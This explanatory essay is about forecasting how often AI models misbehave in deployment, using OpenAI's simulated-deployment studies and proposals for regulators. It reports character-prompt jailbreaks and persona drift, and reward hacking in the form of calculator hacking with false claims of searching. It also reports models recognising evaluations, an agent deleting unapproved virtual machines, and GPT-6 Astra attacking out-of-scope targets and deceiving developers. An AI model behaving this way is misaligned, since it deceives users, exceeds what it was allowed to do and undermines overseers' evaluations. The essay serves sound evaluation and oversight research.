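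In shorter tests, models that were asked harmful questions directly gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When they were first told to play a character likely to comply, they did so 65% to 89% of the time. In a separate test, a model's distance from its default role after one reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then answered harmful questions. Replies close to the default role were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance alone is only a rough guide, because a model playing a demon is about as far from its default role as one playing an angel but gives more harmful answers.

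The model would therefore have seemed fairly well behaved in an evaluation made up of single harmful questions, which could not have tested how it behaves ten turns into a conversation with someone in despair.

Drift is more like a temporary state than a changed disposition of the kind seen in emergent misalignment, because the model's weights do not change during a conversation. In one case, Qwen 3 32B was playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its internal activity returned to the normal range, and it refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues also found that keeping the models' internal activity near its usual level cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable on four standard tests.

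The three models were much weaker than the leading models of the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning. The users were also simulated. The size of the drift may therefore be quite different in current products, but the experiments are good evidence that evaluators should test long emotional conversations separately.

### Whether a model has a character

Emergent misalignment supports the view that models have characters. Training a model to write insecure code can also change its answers about history, medicine and money. If the model's conduct were a collection of unrelated habits, the training should have little effect outside its code. One proposed explanation is that the training strengthens a misaligned persona the model had already learned. Lu and colleagues' scale also suggests that the assistant role is something real in the models' internal activity and measurably affects what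 they do.

Descriptions of character are also useful as what Ryle called inference-tickets. A customer who hears that a model is "reckless with other people's files" has some idea of how it will treat a new kind of file.

On the other side, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports a 2025 argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that companies train models to play an assistant, a fictional character whom nobody has fully described. The model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data, and these patterns may conflict. Dubiński and colleagues' results fit this argument well. They describe models that adopt completely different personas depending on apparently insignificant cues, such as a request to write in a particular format, which would make few people cruel. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas".

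Even so, people's honesty varied a great deal between Hartshorne and May's tests, and we still find it useful to call some people honest. We can reasonably speak of a model's "character" if we mean how it typically behaves in stated kinds of situation. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant role, which is a reason not to rely on a character description in situations nobody has tested.

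When a new kind of failure appears after retraining, even once, the results on emergent misalignment are a reason for evaluators to check unrelated behaviours as well. A model's failure in one area may be accompanied by failures in others, whereas a child's cheating in a game is only weak evidence that the child will steal.

### A model with two states

Suppose a chatbot behaves normally in 99.9% of conversations and fails in 1 of every 100,000 of them. The other 0.1% are long conversations with a user in distress, and there it fails 20% of the time. These figures are invented. The overall failure rate is

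$$0.999\times 0.00001+0.001\times 0.2\approx 0.00021,$$

or about 21 in 100,000. In a million conversations, we should expect about 200 failures among the 1,000 with distressed users and 10 among all the rest. About 95% of failures therefore come from one conversation in a thousand.

Now suppose the developer tests the chatbot on 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the same mix. The probability of seeing no failure is

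$$(1-0.00021)^{3000}\approx 0.53.$$

There is a 95% chance that at least one of the 3,000 conversations involves the dangerous state, a distressed user. On average, three conversations will, but each has an 80% chance of ending without a failure, so the evaluation is slightly more likely than not to record no failures.

If the developer suspects that distress matters, a much smaller test will reveal the problem. In 300 conversations with distressed users, the expected number of failures is 60, which would give an interval of about 16% to 25% for the failure rate. The developer then weights this rate by the share of such conversations in deployment to get an overall forecast.

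This chatbot rarely fails in ordinary conversations. It fails one time in five with distressed users, which is too often for those failures to be out of character. The company can fairly describe the chatbot as reliable in ordinary conversations, but it should say that this does not extend to users in distress.

If the mix of users stays the same and failures are independent, the developer can forecast about 2,100 failures in the next 10 million conversations, and chance alone will usually shift the total by less than 100. The developer can also forecast that about 2,000 of these failures will occur in the roughly 10,000 conversations with distressed users, and can arrange for people to monitor those conversations. But the developer cannot tell from the failure rate which of them will go wrong.

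The forecast is weakest for kinds of failure that nobody has seen. Suppose the chatbot also has a third state, which did not occur in any of the 3,000 random tests. The developer can infer that this state probably occurs in less than 0.1% of conversations. If the chatbot always fails in this state, there could still be up to 100 further failures in 100,000 conversations, nearly five times the known rate. This limit applies only while the conditions of use stay the same. If the third state depends on a tool that the company adds later, the 3,000 tests provide no limit.

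## Making a forecast, checking it and withdrawing it

Suppose the developer with 3,000 clean test conversations tells the regulator that "the model is safe", and a month after release the model insults a user. The developer can reply that an insult is not a safety matter, that the user provoked it, or that the company has changed the model since. Nobody can show the claim was wrong, because nobody agreed beforehand what would count against it.

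### A claim that could turn out wrong

The developer can settle these questions before release by writing the claim in a fuller form:

| Element | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Anything that breaks the written standard from the tests, according to the same grader |
| Model and safeguards | Version 1.3, with the company's standard instructions and safety filter |
| Conditions of use | Text conversations with adults in the company's app, without web search or other tools |
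| Period | The first 30 days after release |
| Rate and range | Best estimate 1 in 6,000 conversations, and very probably no more than 1 in 1,000 |
| Check | The company will grade 100,000 conversations, drawn at random from the period |
| Withdrawal | More than 120 failures in that sample, or any change to the model, safeguards or conditions of use |

Finding no failures in 3,000 test conversations does not justify forecasting that failure is impossible. A common way to avoid an estimate of zero is to add half a failure to the count and one conversation to the total, which gives 0.5/3,001, or about 1 in 6,000. The forecast's limit of 1 in 1,000 is the upper bound from the same tests. The threshold for withdrawing the forecast is 120 failures rather than 100 to allow for chance. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain more than 120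 failures only about 2% of the time.

The forecast still depends on users behaving much as the testers did. But if they behave very differently, the company and the regulator will now probably find out soon after the first month. The grader has to stay the same so that the two counts are comparable.

OpenAI published forecasts with some of these elements in March 2026. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, which means about 47 violations in 100,000 replies. OpenAI specified that the estimate excluded its other safeguards, which should lower the rate of violations in real use, and that it was based on recent conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI said it would have investigated further after "more substantial deterioration" in the most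 safety-relevant categories, but did not say how much deterioration that meant.

### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose a developer tracks 20 behaviours and gives a range for each that it is 80% sure will contain the real rate. About 16 of the ranges should contain the real rate. If only 9 do, the developer is overconfident, and if all 20 do, the ranges are probably wider than they need to be.

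A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of behaviours become more common with each new model, someone who gives every behaviour a 30% chance of becoming more common is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which behaviours to work on.

A scoring rule measures how good a forecast was once the outcome is known. For a forecast rate $p$, followed by $K$ failures in $N$ conversations, the logarithmic score is

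$$S=-\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

Lower scores are better. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by giving the rate they really expect. Suppose the model fails in 10 of 1,000 conversations.

| Forecast failure rate | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 70.1 |
| 1% | 56.0 |
| 3% | 65.2 |
| 10% | 127.3 |

The flat prediction that the model will not misbehave is a forecast of 0%, so a single failure gives it the worst possible score. In the table, the rule penalises a forecast ten times too low by 14 points more than the best forecast, and one ten times too high by 71 points more. This is a weakness in safety work, where underestimating harm is usually the worse mistake, so a regulator should look at the direction of the errors as well as the score.

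### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI makes such forecasts. Instead of inventing test requests, they reuse real ones:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
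3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each known behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the model's real replies and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

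They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers only disallowed content, such as harassment. The other was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model.

The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all the tracked behaviours, it predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of that size. Including smaller changes narrowed the gap on disallowed content to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

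The rates themselves were less reliable, as some of the results for GPT-5.4 show:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
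| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 pairs of behaviours and releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast could achieve a high correlation, because some behaviours are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

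Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would get a better average logarithmic score than the assumption of no change. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The simulation's forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking accounted for most of its loss in score, and its excellent forecast for lying about tools offset much of that loss.

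The simulation was closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first comparison favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

OpenAI registered a single forecast rate for each of 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, rather than a range. If it had predicted that each actual rate would be within a factor of two of the forecast, it would have been right for 15 of them. The other five forecasts were all too low.

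### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. If someone asks for help splitting a restaurant bill, the model might say it looked something up when it only divided one number by another. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

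Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have discovered calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search after they already knew the behaviour existed.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was far worse. It predicted that the problem would almost disappear, but the actual rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

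To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in deployment, so any large difference in rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves the public, which they have since corrected.

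Differences between people's conversations with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.4 mattered less. But the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release. A forecast for the first 30 days may therefore be wrong for the next 30, even if the model has the same name.

### Limits of the study

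The forecasts cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The researchers left out business accounts, developers' use of the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. The method would therefore probably miss a model that gradually leaves its assistant role over ten of its own replies, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

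Another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading, so OpenAI was forecasting how often this grader would flag a reply. If the grader misses half the cases of some behaviour both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high. For several kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be less revealing in future models.

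The timing was also not ideal, because OpenAI revised its forecasts when GPT-5.4 was already in use. It had registered the first ones in March 2026 and replaced them in April because it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes before the revision. For harassment, the March system card's figure of about 47 per 100,000 was closer to the actual 63.4 than the revised forecast of 36.5.

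After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its figures for the simpler methods, both of which had favoured the simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers say the corrected result should not count as confirmation. They published the results at every stage, so readers can see how much the conclusion depended on details of the analysis.

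The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. They searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. If the search never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and there are at most ten new kinds to find, this result rules out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour that occurred in 1 in 50,000 replies could still occur 20,000 times in a billion replies.

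### Agents and outside evaluators

Reusing real conversations makes a test much harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge then saw a real and a simulated transcript and had to say which was real. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The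 judge picked it 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator could use a copy of the original code, the original session, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported less reassuring results from a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, although those came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap in flags stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced suspicion of being evaluated, so voiced suspicion does not seem to explain it.

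A simulator may also leave out the part of a system where the harm would occur. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that screens customer-service agents with simulated conversations. The screening found failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But in the simulation, tools that change records return invented responses, so the screening can't show what a wrong refund would do to a customer's account. The company also evaluates the agents in live use.

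Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations are old and many are very short. However, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents. An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat for a rough check on a chatbot but not on an office agent.

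### Whether later forecasts can be checked

Few published forecasts seem to have been checked against real use so far. Jones and colleagues, for example, checked their forecasts of rare behaviour against larger sets of test requests rather than a real release.

OpenAI published further forecasts alongside GPT-5.5, using conversations with GPT-5.4. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks. Until it checks the GPT-5.5 forecasts, they are not evidence for or against the method. A company could avoid this problem by running the old graders alongside the new ones for one more release.

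For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched to forecasting the difference between the old and new models. It simulated both, so that a flaw affecting both simulations equally would cancel out. It forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished work, and it saw no calculator hacking. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. At that threshold, about two of every 20 behaviours tested would appear to change by chance alone.

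OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with the actual rates. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The check is valuable because a developer can run it before release.

OpenAI has partly checked one of the GPT-5.6 forecasts. The simulation of internal coding work indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

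### Testing the forecasters

Before allowing a release, a regulator could test how well the developer can predict its model's performance. In a 2024 proposal for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Chan calls this a "prediction evaluation". The developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator then designs new tests, describes them to the developer and asks whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator also makes sure that the developer can't run the tests first. The new tests might give the model web search, or ask about chemical weapons that the original tests didn't cover.

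A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its evaluation results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

Chan objects that a developer unsure how far its results generalise could simply run more tests, and that if these also go well, it may not matter that some results surprised it. This is reasonable when tests are easy to run and cover most of what users do. Otherwise, the developer's skill at predicting new results is some evidence about untested situations, provided that the new tests differ from the old ones in the same way that deployment does.

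Everyone might also predict about equally badly. That would be worth discovering once, but testing every developer would then have little point. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that has only basic information, such as the model's size. Such a comparison is essential because if a model passes 95% of tests, anyone can be right 95% of the time by always predicting a pass.

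A regulator that punishes developers mainly for underestimating danger will encourage them to exaggerate it. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and scoring them with a proper scoring rule, would reduce the temptation to exaggerate. But a developer that badly wants to release its model may care more about the regulator's decision than about its score.

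OpenAI's study is close to what Chan proposed. It is better in one respect, because it compared predictions with real use rather than with more tests. However, OpenAI chose the behaviours, built the graders and scored its own forecasts. A regulator would want someone else to do at least the scoring.

### When to withdraw a forecast

Some events should make the developer less confident in a forecast, while others make it void, meaning it no longer applies. The table uses the earlier forecast of at most 1 failure in 1,000 conversations.

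| Event | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| 60 failures in the sample of 100,000 | Keep the limit of 1 in 1,000, but raise the best estimate from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 1,700 |
| 150 failures in the sample | Withdraw the forecast and look for the cause |
| The grader turns out to miss half of all failures | Raise the limit to 1 in 500 and improve the grader |
| The model recognised most of the 3,000 conversations as tests | Widen the range and test again in a way that is harder to recognise |
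| The company adds web search | Treat the forecast as void for conversations that use it |
| The company opens the app to schoolchildren | Treat the forecast as void for them |
| The company releases a new version of the model | Make a new forecast |

A void forecast may still turn out to be right. If version 1.4 differs from version 1.3 only in its spelling, the failure rate will probably stay the same, but the developer needs new evidence to say so. Assuming this is risky, because the rates of 11 of the 20 behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

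A company may also have to change its safeguards during the forecast period, for instance to stop a new attack. It should do so at once, even though this voids the forecast. It can still check the forecast against conversations from before the change.

#### Rare and severe failures

A developer with a long record of good forecasts for rude replies and false claims deserves some trust when it makes another forecast of that kind. The record is much weaker evidence about a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial tests for anything rarer.

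Severe failures may also have different causes from common ones. In the simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received no flags at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. But the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated network that appeared to have internet access. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it is unclear how much this affected its actions. The coding tasks gave little basis for predicting these results, because few programmers ever put a model in that situation.

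There is some evidence that common and severe failures go together. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misbehaviour in the replies of 15 models to WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This may be because models that behave well in ordinary chats also tend to behave well when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failings too. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, so the agreement is weak support for a claim about severe harm.

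Researchers are trying to produce realistic examples of rare misbehaviour so that developers can study it before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this and finds that no earlier training method does better than simply sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on those examples. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, collecting 100 examples this way would take about a billion samples.

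The threshold for withdrawing a claim about severe harm should therefore be much lower than 120 failures. A developer might forecast that its model will give usable help with a weapon in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations. One confirmed case in the first million would not refute that forecast, since even if the forecast were correct, there could be about a 10% chance of seeing a case that early. The developer should still suspend the claim and investigate, because it cannot wait for enough cases to estimate a rate.
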